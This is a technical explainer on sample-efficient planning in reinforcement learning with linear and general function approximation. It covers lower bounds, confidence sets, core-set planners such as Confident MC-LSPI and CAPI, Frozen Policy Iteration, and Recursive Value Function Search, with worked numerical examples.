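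Many nearly perpendicular vectors fit into a space of moderate dimension, so about 27,000 features are enough to represent the values of the leaves of a 50-level tree to within 0.1, even though the tree has about 560 trillion leaves. A planner that checks leaves one by one would still have to check half of them on average.

The greedy-policy bound does not help here, because it implies only that a planner with the right weights would act well, not that it can find those weights with a reasonable number of samples. Du and colleagues interpret the difficulty as distribution mismatch, meaning that the agent does not know which distribution its errors need to be small on. They point out that the agent already knows where every action leads, so the difficulty is not exploration in the usual sense, and that regression would be easy on a fixed data distribution. The tree's coverability is exponential,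 because a separate policy leads to each leaf.

Du and colleagues left open whether perfect features would be enough. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári showed that they are not if only Q⋆ must be linear in the features. In their setting, the planner can query any state and action and has access to all the features. Transitions are deterministic, rewards are between 0 and 1, and only the rewards at the last step are random. However, the number of actions is exponential in d. Any planner that guarantees a loss below 9/128 from every state needs at least min(e^{Ω(d)}, Ω(2^H)) queries in the worst case, where Ω hides constant factors.

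In this construction, one secret action is optimal in every state. Taking it gives a reward and ends the game. Any other action that the agent has not yet taken moves it one step forward without a reward, and repeating an action ends the game without a reward. The reward for the secret action shrinks by a factor of at least about 1.5 with each step of delay. At the last step, the other actions give random rewards that contain information about the secret action, but the chance of a nonzero reward is exponentially small in H.

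So the planner can either guess the secret action or look for these very rare rewards. With 2,561 features and 50 steps, the proof gives about 485 million actions and a less than one-in-a-billion chance of seeing a reward at the end. A reliable planner needs at least 34 million queries on average, even though 2,561 weights determine the whole value function. Ordinary regression would be easy if the planner could measure Q⋆ directly, but Q⋆ for a wrong action is the reward for taking it and then playing optimally, which requires already knowing the secret action.

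The obvious way around this is to work backwards from the last step, fitting each step's values to backups of the next. Weisz and colleagues analyze this method and show how fast its errors can grow. At each step it measures backups at a small, carefully chosen set of state-action pairs and extrapolates to the rest. The extrapolation can enlarge an error by a factor of about √(2d), and the next regression then uses the enlarged error in its targets. If sampling noise adds an error of up to β to each measurement, the error k steps from the end is at most

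β · [ (2 + √(2d))^k − 1 ].

With 50 features, the error bound grows by a factor of 12 per step. A noise level of 0.001 gives a bound of 1.7 after three steps and 249 after five. Backups in a table don't have this problem because they don't extrapolate. The method can still guarantee a loss of at most δ, but it needs on the order of H⁵(2d)^{H+1}/δ² queries. The lower bound implies that no planner can avoid exponential growth altogether under these assumptions.

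### Assumptions that restore tractability

These are worst-case results. The hard examples resemble combination locks, where a wrong attempt gives almost no clue to the right one. Extra assumptions can exclude such problems. The table summarizes the main results for exactly linear values. "Polynomial" means that the number of queries is polynomial in d, H and the desired accuracy.

| What is linear | Further assumption | Simulator access | Queries |
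|---|---|---|---|
| Q⋆ | Deterministic transitions and rewards | Online | Polynomial |
| Q⋆ | Best action better than the rest by a constant margin | Unrestricted | Polynomial |
| Q⋆ | Same margin | Online | Exponential |
| V⋆ | Fixed number of actions | Local | Polynomial |
| V⋆ and Q⋆, in all states | All features known in advance | Online | Polynomial |
| V⋆ and Q⋆, in reachable states only | None | Unrestricted | Exponential |
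| Q of every policy | None | Local | Polynomial |

If nothing is random, each trajectory either matches the planner's prediction or gives a new exact equation for the weights. There are only d weights, so the prediction can be wrong at most d times. In the secret-action example, random rewards at the last step were enough to make this argument fail.

A constant margin between the best and second-best actions also excludes that example, where the differences at the last step are exponentially small. With a margin, a planner can identify the best actions at the last step exactly and work backwards without accumulating small errors, but only if it can reach that step. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) constructs an environment in which every action has at least a 50% chance of ending the episode. An online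 learner almost never reaches step 50 and needs exponentially many samples despite the margin. Local access would overcome this particular obstacle by letting the learner save each new state and retry from there. Any action not designed to end the episode continues with a probability of at least 1/6, so the learner would need at most about 300 attempts on average to reach step 50.

Fewer actions help only if there are very few. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) proves an exponential lower bound that already applies when the number of actions is about the smaller of d^{1/4} and √H. For a fixed number of actions A, the number of queries their planner needs is polynomial in (dH/δ)^A. If dH/δ is 1,000, (dH/δ)^A is a million for two actions and 10^15 for five. The result covers a linear V⋆, but for a linear Q⋆ it requires deterministic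 transitions, and they left random transitions open.

Linearity in unreachable states makes a large difference because features that fit the values everywhere contain information about states the agent could never reach, and a planner can exploit that information. Such features are hard to find in practice. In robotics, for example, the set of reachable states often has a complicated shape.

Assuming that every policy's value function is linear is stronger than assuming only that Q⋆ is linear, but it lets the planner use rollouts. The planner can estimate the value of its current policy from simulated rewards, improve the policy and repeat, without fitting values to its own earlier estimates. Errors then don't multiply at every step, though standard policy iteration can still enlarge them by the square of the effective horizon, or 10,000 at γ = 0.99. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration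 for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) reduces this factor to the effective horizon, which is 100. Its planner changes an action only if the estimated improvement exceeds twice the margin of error, so an update cannot make the policy worse.

This planner also works when the features are slightly wrong. If they represent every policy's values to within ε, its loss is at most about √d · ε/(1−γ), up to logarithmic factors, and a substantially better guarantee would require exponentially many queries. In the binary tree, with 27,000 features and an error of 0.1, √d · ε alone is about 16, while the highest possible reward is 1. The guarantee is therefore vacuous for the tree, as it must be given the lower bound.

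Neural networks are not linear in a fixed set of features, so none of these assumptions applies to them directly. Mhammedi and colleagues instead assume low coverability, which excludes all the hard examples above. They prove that, under this assumption and with local access, a function class containing Q⋆ is enough. The class need not satisfy Bellman completeness, because resets let the learner estimate every function's Bellman backups directly. The algorithm in this proof is computationally inefficient. Their more practical algorithm needs a stricter condition, pushforward coverability, along with stronger assumptions about the values.

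## What is a confidence set, and how do linear planners use one?

A learned value function returns one number for each state, with no indication of how well the data support it. A confidence set contains every function that fits the data almost as well as the best one. The more widely these functions' predictions for a new state differ, the less precisely the data determine its value. When value functions are linear in known features, a planner can calculate exactly how much the predictions differ and use this to decide where it needs more data.

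### Functions that fit the data

Suppose a learner has measured values at n state-action pairs x₁, …, xₙ, and f̂ is the function in its class F with the smallest total squared error on those measurements. The confidence set contains every f in F for which

Σ ( f(xᵢ) − f̂(xᵢ) )² ≤ β.

The width of the set at a new pair x is the difference between the highest and lowest values its functions give to x. If the set contains the true function, f̂(x) can be wrong by at most this width. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) builds such sets for unknown rewards and transitions, and *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) describes the construction as classical.

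The threshold β must be large enough that noise in the measurements rarely excludes the true function. This assumes realizability, since a set drawn from F cannot contain a function that is not in F. For a finite class, *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gives

β = 8σ² · ln( |F|/δ ),

where σ is the scale of the noise and δ controls the chance of failure. With 1,000 functions, σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, β is about 23. After 100 measurements, the set excludes any function that differs from f̂ by 0.5 at every measured pair, because its squared distance is 25. After 10,000 measurements, a difference of 0.05 at every pair is enough. But a function that agrees with f̂ on all the data stays in the set whatever it predicts elsewhere. The width at a new pair therefore depends on how freely functions in the class can vary there while still matching the data.

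### Width in the linear case

For a linear class, Q(x) = φ(x)ᵀθ, where φ(x) is a vector of d known features and θ is a vector of unknown weights. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the measured pairs. The learner usually adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the squared error, which keeps the weights finite in directions without data. With y for the vector of measured values, the best weights are

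θ̂ = V⁻¹Φᵀy, where V = λI + ΦᵀΦ.

The squared distance on the data between the functions with weights θ and θ̂ is (θ − θ̂)ᵀΦᵀΦ(θ − θ̂). If the penalty is included here too, the confidence set becomes an ellipsoid around θ̂:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ β.

To find the width, write z for θ − θ̂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|φᵀz| = |(V^{−1/2}φ)ᵀ(V^{1/2}z)| ≤ √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) · √(zᵀVz) ≤ √β · √(φᵀV⁻¹φ).

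A z proportional to V⁻¹φ reaches this limit, so the true value lies within √β · √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) of the estimate, and the width is twice that. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) also uses a closed form like this for linear classes.

Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and the data consist of 100 measurements with features (1, 0) and one with features (0, 1). Then V is diagonal, with entries 101 and 2.

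| Features of the new pair | φᵀV⁻¹φ | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.186 | 0.43 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.324 | 0.57 |
| (0, 1) | 0.500 | 0.71 |

The prediction for (0, 1) is about seven times as uncertain as the prediction for (1, 0). One more measurement along (0, 1) would reduce its uncertainty from 0.71 to 0.58, whereas one more along (1, 0) would change almost nothing. The formula does not use the measured values, so a planner can calculate how much a measurement would help before making it. For the same reason, a poor fit to the data does not increase the width.

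### Why this differs from counting visits

A visit count treats each state separately, while the formula pools states with similar features. The agent's uncertainty is only 0.10 in a state with features (1, 0), even if it has never visited that state. If each arm of a bandit has its own feature, nothing can be pooled and the two approaches coincide. The uncertainty of arm i is then 1/√(λ + nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of times the arm has been pulled, and it shrinks with nᵢ in the same way as UCB1's bonus.

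Visits within a tree search usually add no data. Suppose AlphaZero's search passes 10,000 times through a position whose features are (0, 1). PUCT's bonus becomes very small, but the uncertainty is still 0.71 because the search has measured no returns and so has added no rows to Φ. A rollout that collects real rewards would add a row.

### Optimism, pessimism and testing

Suppose a planner must choose between two actions and √β is 1. Action A has features (1, 0) and an estimated value of 5, and action B has features (0, 1) and an estimated value of 4.5. With the data in the example, A's value lies between 4.90 and 5.10, and B's lies between 3.79 and 5.21.

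An optimistic planner compares the upper ends and chooses B. *Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation* (2024) describes a standard algorithm of this type, optimistic least squares. If the confidence set contains the true function, the upper end for the chosen action is at least as high as the true value of the best action. The loss is therefore at most the width of the interval at the chosen action. The loss may be large when the interval is wide, but the planner then gains a measurement where data are scarce.

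The eluder dimension of a function class limits how many times the confidence set's width can be large before the data narrow the set. For a linear class, it is the number of features, up to a logarithmic factor, but it is exponential even for a single neuron of a common type, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023).

A pessimistic learner compares the lower ends and chooses A. This suits a learner that has a fixed dataset and so cannot find out what B is worth. The learner is sure of a value of at least 4.90, though it may miss an action that is better by up to 0.31.

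A planner with a simulator can also test actions. It sets a limit on the uncertainty it will accept and, because B's uncertainty exceeds that limit, measures B before comparing the two actions. Reducing B's uncertainty to A's level would take 99 more measurements. Unlike an optimistic agent in the real environment, the planner loses no reward if B turns out to be bad. But it must choose which state-action pairs to measure, because with billions of states it cannot measure them all.

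### Core states supplied in advance

Early planners of this type needed the pairs to be chosen for them. *Efficient Planning in Large MDPs with Weak Linear Function Approximation* (Shariff and Szepesvári, 2020) assumes that the planner is given a set of core states such that the feature vector of every other state is a weighted average of theirs. The error in a weighted average of the core states' value estimates is no larger than the largest error among those estimates. The planner therefore interpolates instead of extrapolating, which avoids the growth of errors that makes backward regression so inefficient.

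Their planner simulates actions only from the core states and the current state. It chooses an action by solving a linear program with constraints for those states alone. It requires only V⋆ to be nearly linear in the features. If the features represent V⋆ to within ε, solving the program exactly loses at most 20γε/(1−γ) per action. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.18 per action and 1.8 in total.

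Core states are hard to find because, without further structure, someone must check the features of every state. For some features, even the smallest core set contains every state. This happens, for example, when all feature vectors are different and have length 1, because none is then a weighted average of the others.

When the value function of every policy is linear, a much smaller set is enough, because the planner can extrapolate a limited distance. But the methods that choose such a set in advance also need a list of all the features, which a planner with only local access to a simulator doesn't have. Their computing time grows with the number of states and actions.

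### Confident MC-LSPI, step by step

*Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation* (Yin, Hao and colleagues, 2022) removed this requirement by building the core set during planning. Its algorithm, Confident MC-LSPI (Monte Carlo least-squares policy iteration), starts from a known state and needs only local access. It assumes that the value function of every policy is linear in the features, that feature vectors have length at most 1, and that rewards are between 0 and 1.

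1. The planner pairs the starting state with each available action and puts these pairs in the core set, skipping any that the pairs already in the set cover.
2. From each core pair, it runs many rollouts under its current policy and averages the total discounted reward.
3. At every state it meets in a rollout, it calculates φᵀ(λI + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ for each available action, where the rows of Φ are now the features of the core pairs. If the result exceeds 1 for any action, the planner abandons the rollout, adds that pair to the core set and starts again from its initial policy.
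4. If all the rollouts finish without finding such a pair, the planner fits weights θ̂ to the average rewards by least squares.
5. Its next policy takes the action with the highest φᵀθ̂ in each state. The planner returns to step 2 and, after a fixed number of policy updates, outputs the last policy it has tested.

The check in step 3 includes actions that the current policy would not take, because the policy update will compare all actions. Overestimates of untried actions misled the search that Hallak and colleagues added to trained Atari agents. Checking an action requires only its features, so it uses no simulator queries.

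With λ = 1, as in the two-feature example, every pair would pass the check, because the result cannot exceed 1 even with no data. Yin and colleagues use a very small λ instead. Suppose λ is 0.0001 and the core set contains one pair, with features (1, 0). A new pair with features (0.6, 0) gives 0.36 and passes. A pair with features (0.99, 0.14) gives about 197 and fails, because the core set contains no information about the second feature. Once the core set also contains a pair with features (0, 1), every feature vector passes, so two measured pairs are enough for any number of states.

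The estimated value of a pair that passes is a weighted sum of the average rewards measured at the core pairs, and the squares of the weights add up to at most 1. If there are C core pairs and each measurement is off by at most η, the estimate is therefore off by at most √C · η, plus a small term from the penalty λ.

Because the targets are the rewards of complete rollouts, the error grows this way once per policy, not once per time step as in backward regression.

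### Why the core set stays small

Each restart adds a pair, so the algorithm finishes only if it eventually stops finding new ones. Yin and colleagues prove that it does by tracking the determinant of V. Adding a pair with features φ multiplies the determinant by 1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ. Since the planner adds only pairs for which φᵀV⁻¹φ exceeds 1, the determinant more than doubles each time. But feature vectors of length at most 1 cannot make it grow that fast indefinitely. After t additions it is at most (t/d + λ)^d, and it started at λ^d, so

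2^t · λ^d < (t/d + λ)^d.

With 50 features and λ = 10⁻⁹, this allows at most about 1,750 core pairs, however many states the problem has. In general, the limit is proportional to d · ln(1/λ), up to smaller terms. It is essentially the eluder dimension of a linear class, which also limits how often an optimistic planner can encounter a large width.

### From accurate core pairs to a good policy

The check makes the estimates accurate only for covered pairs, those that pass it, but standard guarantees for policy iteration require accurate values everywhere. Yin and colleagues consider a hypothetical second planner that uses the true values of all uncovered pairs. Its values are accurate everywhere, so the standard guarantees apply to it. After its last restart, the real planner never encounters an uncovered pair in a rollout, so the hypothetical planner, given the same random outcomes, would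 make the same rollouts and fit the same weights. The real planner's policy is therefore nearly optimal too, but only from the starting state. The theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that starts in a region the rollouts never reached.

The number of simulator queries is polynomial in d, the effective horizon and the desired accuracy, but the theorem's settings are far from practical. With 50 features, γ = 0.9 and weights of length at most 10, the formula gives about 70 trillion rollouts from each core pair to ensure, with 95% probability, that the planner loses at most 1 out of a possible total reward of 10. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, so far fewer rollouts might work, but the theorem does not show this.

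Yin and colleagues also analyze a variant, Confident MC-Politex, which changes its policy more gradually. It chooses actions with probabilities that depend on the sum of all its past value estimates, and it outputs one of its policies at random. This makes it less sensitive to errors in the features but requires many more queries.

### What Confident Approximate Policy Iteration improves

If every value estimate is within ω of the truth, a greedy update in Confident MC-LSPI may replace an action with one that is worse by up to 2ω. As in standard policy iteration, repeated updates can then multiply the error by the square of the effective horizon.

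Weisz and colleagues avoid this with Confident Approximate Policy Iteration (CAPI), which changes the action in a state only if

estimate for the current action + ω < highest estimate − ω.

Suppose ω is 0.5 and the current action has an estimate of 4.0, so it could be worth as much as 4.5. The policy doesn't switch to an alternative with an estimate of 4.8, because that alternative could be worth only 4.3. It does switch to one with an estimate of 5.2, which is worth at least 4.7. The rule compares a pessimistic value for the alternative with an optimistic value for the current action.

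Errors therefore accumulate more slowly. If one policy loses at most Δ compared with the optimal policy, the next loses at most 4ω + γΔ. Repeated updates reduce the bound to about 4ω/(1−γ), which is 4 when ω is 0.01 and γ is 0.99. The corresponding bound for greedy updates is 2ω/(1−γ)², which is 200 for the same values.

A second improvement saves queries. Confident MC-LSPI discards all its measurements whenever it adds a core pair. With C core pairs, it can restart up to C times, and after each restart it measures up to C pairs for every policy update. Weisz and colleagues' planner instead keeps a sequence of policies, one for each level from 0 to roughly the effective horizon, with a stronger guarantee at each level. New core pairs enter at level 0. When the planner has measured every pair at one level, it applies the CAPI update in the covered states and passes the pairs on to the next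 level. Once the core pairs at a level cover a state, the policy at that level never changes its action there, so measurements whose rollouts stayed within covered states remain valid, and the planner makes each one only once per level.

The table compares the bounds, omitting constants and logarithmic factors, where H = 1/(1−γ) and ε is the largest error in representing any policy's values with the features. The last column assumes perfect features and gives the number of queries needed for a loss of at most κ. For CAPI, this number follows from setting the accuracy of the estimates to κ/(H√d).

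| Planner | Loss with feature error ε | Queries for that loss | Queries for loss κ when ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident MC-LSPI | √d · H² · ε | d²H⁴/ε² | d³H⁸/κ² |
| Confident MC-Politex | √d · H · ε | dH⁵/ε⁴ | d³H⁹/κ⁴ |
| CAPI | √d · H · ε | dH⁴/ε² | d²H⁶/κ² |

With 50 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss bound is about 7 for CAPI and about 700 for Confident MC-LSPI. The total reward cannot exceed 100, so only CAPI's bound is informative. With perfect features, CAPI also needs fewer queries by a factor of dH², which is 500,000 in this example.

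In exchange, CAPI needs about H times as much memory and computation for planning as Confident MC-LSPI. Its final policy is also slower to use, by a factor of about d²H, because the planner must find which level covers a state before it can look up the action. Weisz and colleagues prove that no planner can use substantially fewer queries, except perhaps by improving the dependence on H.

*Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in $q_\pi$-realizable Constrained MDPs* (2024) extends the incremental core set to problems where the policy must also satisfy a constraint. As in the other planners, the value estimates are guaranteed only in covered states.

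### The same check without resets

These planners return to each core pair many times, which is impossible for an agent acting in the real world. If starting states are random, the agent may never see the same state twice. It then cannot repeat a measurement after changing its policy, and the returns it has already recorded come from its earlier policies.

*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) overcomes this problem for deterministic transitions. Its agent applies nearly the same check at each state, taking an uncovered action if there is one and otherwise acting greedily. At the end of an episode, it stores only the last uncovered state-action pair and the total reward from that point on. All the states after that pair were covered, and the agent never changes its action in a covered state again. The stored total is therefore a valid sample for every later policy, so the agent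 doesn't have to repeat the measurement.

If the feature error is small enough, the agent loses more than κ in at most about d²H⁴/κ² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where H is the episode length. According to Ke and colleagues, no earlier algorithm for this setting was efficient in both data and computation without a simulator. The case of random transitions remains open. The proof fails there because one trajectory may stay in covered states while others from the same pair leave them.

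Ke and colleagues also tested the algorithm on two simple balancing tasks, CartPole and InvertedPendulum, averaging over five runs. It learned better when it froze its actions in covered states than when it kept updating them. This supports the explanation that outdated returns are harmful, but the tasks have few dimensions and the features were a simple grid, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger problems.

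### When values are not linear

All three algorithms assume that the features can at least approximately represent the value function of every policy, including very bad ones. The assumption has to be this strong because the earlier lower bounds show that a planner may need exponentially many queries if only Q⋆ is linear.

The check cannot detect a violation of the assumption, because it uses only the features, not the measured values. KataGo's failures illustrate the risk. Suppose a Go planner's features did not distinguish a large ring of stones from an ordinary safe group. After many measurements of ordinary groups, the planner would treat the ring as covered and give it the same high value, with a small width. The width measures only uncertainty about the weights, so more data on ordinary groups would shrink it further without correcting the ring's value.

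Adding features can help. Ke and colleagues point out that it never makes this assumption false if it was true before, although it can break Bellman completeness. But adding features also increases d, which increases the size of the core set and the number of queries. The loss bound is proportional to √d · ε, so doubling the number of features improves the bound only if the feature error falls by more than about 29%.

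A weaker assumption requires linear values only for policies that a planner would plausibly consider. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, study this assumption for policies that are greedy with respect to some linear function, the kind that Confident MC-LSPI also produces. They prove that finding a policy within 0.05 of the best one in this class is NP-hard, even with unrestricted simulator access, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. For softmax policies, which choose actions at random but favor those with higher scores, they prove under a stronger hypothesis that the computing time grows nearly exponentially in d^{1/3}.

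These results concern computing time, so they do not rule out a planner that needs few queries but a lot of computation. In Karimi and Tan's problem, the features that define the policies can also differ from those that represent the values. Confident MC-LSPI uses the same features for both, and the theorem does not directly rule out an efficient planner for that narrower case.

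## How does recursive value function search detect distribution shift?

Recursive Value Function Search (RVFS), which Mhammedi and colleagues published in 2024, detects distribution shift by checking whether the value functions that fit its existing data agree about a new state. An earlier algorithm applied the same idea to whole distributions of states. Planners with linear core sets can instead use a state's features alone to check whether their data cover it, but a neural network has no fixed set of features to check in this way.

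### An oracle that compares two distributions

Suppose a learner has fitted a function to states from a distribution D₁, and its mean squared error there is at most ε₁. The oracle in *Provably Efficient Q-learning with Function Approximation via Distribution Shift Error Checking Oracle* computes how large the error could be on another distribution D₂:

v = max over f₁, f₂ in the class of E[(f₁ − f₂)²] under D₂, subject to E[(f₁ − f₂)²] ≤ ε₁ under D₁.

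One function represents the learner's estimate and the other represents Q⋆. If v is small, the estimate must be accurate on D₂ too. If v reaches a chosen threshold, the oracle returns True, meaning the error on D₂ could be large. The calculation uses only the states, not rewards.

For linear functions, v is ε₁ times the largest eigenvalue of M₁^{−1/2} M₂ M₁^{−1/2}, where M₁ and M₂ are the averages of φφᵀ under D₁ and D₂. The full version adds a small penalty to M₁. Suppose 99% of the states in D₁ have features (1, 0) and 1% have features (0, 1), while D₂ contains equal shares of both. The eigenvalues are then about 0.5 and 50, so a mean squared error of 0.001 on D₁ could become 0.05 on D₂.

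The paper's learning algorithm, Difference Maximization Q-learning, works backwards from the last step of an episode. For each step, it keeps a collection of exploration policies that reach different states at that step. To learn the value of an action at step h, it follows an exploration policy to step h, takes the action, and then acts greedily on its estimates for the later steps. The reward it collects is a good training target only if those estimates are accurate in the states it reaches. The algorithm therefore calls the oracle for every later step, starting with the last. When the oracle returns True for a step, the algorithm adds the policy that reached that step to the step's collection and relearns the step's values from the wider data.

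Each True result means that the new policy reaches directions in feature space that the old data covered poorly. With d features, this can happen only a limited number of times. The proof gives a limit of 12d · ln(d/ε) exploration policies per step, which is about 10,600 for 50 features and an accuracy ε of one in a million.

The algorithm needs no resets, but it assumes a linear Q⋆ with a minimum gap between the best action and any worse one. Online learning can still take exponentially many samples under these assumptions, so the paper adds a low-variance condition. For every policy π and step, there must be a moderate constant C with

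E[(V⋆ − V^π)²] ≤ C · (E[V⋆ − V^π])².

This excludes the earlier example in which every action has at least a 50% chance of ending the episode. If a policy loses reward only in episodes that reach step 50, and an episode gets that far with probability p, then C must be at least 1/p. The episode has 49 earlier chances to end, so 1/p is more than 500 trillion.

The paper leaves open how often the oracle can return True for nonlinear functions. RVFS limits the number of failed checks by using resets and an assumption about the environment.

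### The test for a single action

RVFS keeps three objects for each step h:

- an estimate V̂_h of the value of states at that step;
- a core set C_h of state-action pairs from step h − 1, whose next states supply the training data for V̂_h;
- a confidence set of all the functions in the class that stay close to V̂_h on those next states.

RVFS chooses an action in a state by using resets to estimate each action's Bellman backup and taking the action with the highest estimate. Estimating one backup to within about 0.1 with a one-in-a-million chance of failure takes about 2,800 samples.

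The test for taking action a in state x computes

max over f in the confidence set of | E[V̂_h(x′)] − E[f(x′)] |,

where x′ is the random next state. The test fails if this disagreement exceeds a small multiple of the target accuracy ε. The immediate reward plays no part because it is the same for every f. If the confidence set contains the true value function, passing the test means that V̂_h predicts the action's value accurately.

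Suppose an action leads to a familiar state with probability 0.9 and to an unfamiliar one with probability 0.1. Plausible functions differ from V̂_h by up to 0.1 in the familiar state and up to 6 in the unfamiliar one. The disagreement could be as large as 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.69, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the test would fail. If the unfamiliar state had a probability of only 0.01, the disagreement would be at most 0.16 and the test would pass. The estimate for that state might be wrong by 6, but this would change the value of the action by only 0.06.

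When a distribution is poorly covered, the earlier oracle stores a policy that generates it, whereas RVFS can store the exact pair that failed and return to it any number of times.

### One call, line by line

RVFS consists of a procedure that calls itself. The call for step h does the following.

1. From each pair in C_h, it runs rollouts with the current greedy policy. It does this for each later step ℓ, from the last step H back to h + 1, and stops each rollout at step ℓ − 1.
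2. In the state where a rollout stops, it applies the test to every available action, using V̂_ℓ and its confidence set.
3. If a test fails, it adds the state-action pair to C_ℓ. It then calls the procedure for steps ℓ, ℓ − 1, …, h + 1 in turn, which refits their values, and starts again from line 1.
4. Once every test passes, it draws many next states from each pair in C_h. It estimates the value of each one by averaging the total reward of rollouts under the greedy policy.
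5. It fits V̂_h to these averages by least squares.
6. It builds a new confidence set from all functions f in the class for which

Σ over pairs in C_h of [ average of (V̂_h(x′) − f(x′))² over the sampled next states ] ≤ ε_reg²,

where ε_reg is a small tolerance.

The search starts with a call for step 0, which tests rollouts from the environment's starting states. This call has no value function to fit, so the search ends when all its tests pass.

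Line 2 covers actions that the greedy policy would not take, because the policy has to compare all actions to choose one. Line 3 also refits the steps between h and ℓ, because their training targets came from rollouts that used the old V̂_ℓ.

Line 6 sums the squared differences over the core set, so an error after one pair counts in full however large the set is. Suppose there are 1,000 core pairs, and a function differs from V̂_h by 1 after one of them and agrees with it after all the others. The average squared difference is only 0.001, but the sum is 1, so a small tolerance excludes the function.

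Each RVFS test maximizes or minimizes the average value of the new next states, subject to the limit on squared differences from the existing data, so RVFS never has to list the functions in a confidence set. Mhammedi and colleagues call RVFS computationally efficient because this optimization is convex over the space of functions. It is provably easy to solve when the functions are linear in their parameters. For a neural network, it is generally not convex in the weights, so the efficiency result does not carry over directly.

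### A three-step example

In this example, the first move goes left to state A or right to state B. State A leads only to C, and B leads to D or E. Only the third step gives a reward.

| State | Step | True value | Current estimate | Data so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | None |
| B | 2 | 5 | 4.5 | None |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| D | 3 | 1 | 9 | None |
| E | 3 | 5 | 3 | None |

Suppose the function class can give any value to any state, and refitting changes an estimate only where there are data.

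The greedy policy first goes left, because the estimate for A is 6, which is more than 4.5. The move from A to C passes its test because RVFS has data on C, but the first move to the left fails because plausible functions disagree about A. RVFS adds the move to the left to the core set for step 2 and runs rollouts from A. These earn 4, so the estimate for A falls from 6 to 4.

The tests start again, and now the greedy policy goes right, because 4.5 is more than 4. Its rollouts reach B for the first time. Both moves from B fail their tests, one after the other, and new rollouts correct the estimates for D from 9 to 1 and for E from 3 to 5. The estimate for D was wrong from the start, but no test reached it until the refit in step 2 changed the policy's first move.

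Next, the test of the first move to the right fails because there are still no data on B itself. Rollouts from B now go to E and earn 5, so the estimate for B becomes 5. After RVFS also fits the value of the starting state, every test passes and the policy goes right.

The order of these corrections matters. If RVFS had fitted B before testing its two moves, the rollouts would have gone to D, whose estimate was 9, and earned only 1. The estimate for B would have dropped to 1, so the agent would have gone left and earned 4 instead of 5. The overestimate at step 3 would have caused an underestimate at step 2. RVFS could not have detected the mistake from the regression data, because the rollouts would have in fact earned 1.

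### A policy that works without the simulator

The policy RVFS finds needs the simulator for every decision, because it looks one step ahead. This is acceptable in a board game but not for a robot acting in the real world. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore add a final step, behavior cloning, which runs the RVFS policy in the simulator, records its actions, and trains a separate policy to choose the same actions directly from the state.

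Imitation can also cause distribution shift, because one wrong action can lead the new policy to states that the demonstrations did not cover. The new policy must therefore rarely make mistakes, and the class of policies used for imitation must contain a suitable one.

### Why the tests eventually stop failing

A new core pair helps only if it teaches RVFS about states that other pairs may also lead to. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore assume low pushforward coverability:

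C_push = max over steps, min over μ, max over (x, a, x′) of P(x′ | x, a)/μ(x′).

Here μ is a single distribution over the states at one step, and it must cover the next states of every state-action pair. Ordinary coverability only requires a distribution to cover the states each policy visits over many episodes. At each step, the minimum is the sum, over all next states, of the highest probability that any single state-action pair leads to that state.

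A low C_push limits the number of failures. A state counts as covered once the core pairs lead to it often enough. Until every state is covered, the core pairs can put a total probability of at most 2C_push on uncovered states. Plausible functions nearly agree on covered states and can differ by at most H elsewhere, because each reward is at most 1. A disagreement of ε therefore requires a probability of roughly ε/H on uncovered states, which allows about 2C_push · H/ε failures. The proven limit is 8C_push · H/ε core pairs per step. With C_push = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 8,000 pairs, regardless of the number of states.

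Pushforward coverability, C_push, is at most the number of hidden states in a block Markov decision process. But it can be high even when ordinary coverability is low. Suppose a robot's camera also shows a television that plays one of a million videos, chosen at random before the episode begins. No policy can make any video more likely, so ordinary coverability stays low. But once a video is playing, the next image will come from the same video. A distribution that covers all these next images must spread its weight over a million videos, so C_push is at least a million. If the television switched to a random video at every step, C_push would be low.

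Mhammedi and colleagues extend RVFS to such background noise when it is weakly correlated from one step to the next. They round each action's estimated value to a grid with a random offset, so that small errors caused by the background are less likely to change the chosen action. This removes the need for an action gap in these problems, but the bound on the number of episodes grows as H³⁶/ε²⁶.

### What the function class must contain

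RVFS trains its value functions on the returns of its current policy. That policy may not be optimal, so a function class that contains only V⋆ might not fit these returns. There are two ways to avoid this problem.

One approach is to assume a gap Δ, meaning that the best action in every state is better than any other by more than Δ. Sufficiently accurate estimates then identify the best actions exactly, so the rollouts measure V⋆. It is enough for the value class to contain V⋆ and the policy class to contain the optimal policy. The accuracy that RVFS uses internally must be at most Δ/8.

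The other way needs no gap but assumes that the value function class contains the value function of every policy. The policy class must also contain the greedy improvement of every policy, a condition known as policy completeness. Mhammedi and colleagues note that both conditions need to hold only for near-optimal policies, so a network does not have to represent the values of policies that are far from optimal.

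If neither set of assumptions holds, the test can pass even when the estimate is wrong. The functions in the confidence set may all share an error because the class contains no function without it. RVFS detects disagreement within its class. A richer class makes undetected errors less likely but requires more data for regression.

### What the bound proves

Under either set of assumptions, RVFS with imitation finds a policy that loses at most 2ε, with high probability. The number of episodes is at most about

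C_push⁸ · H²³ · A/ε¹³,

up to constants and logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions.

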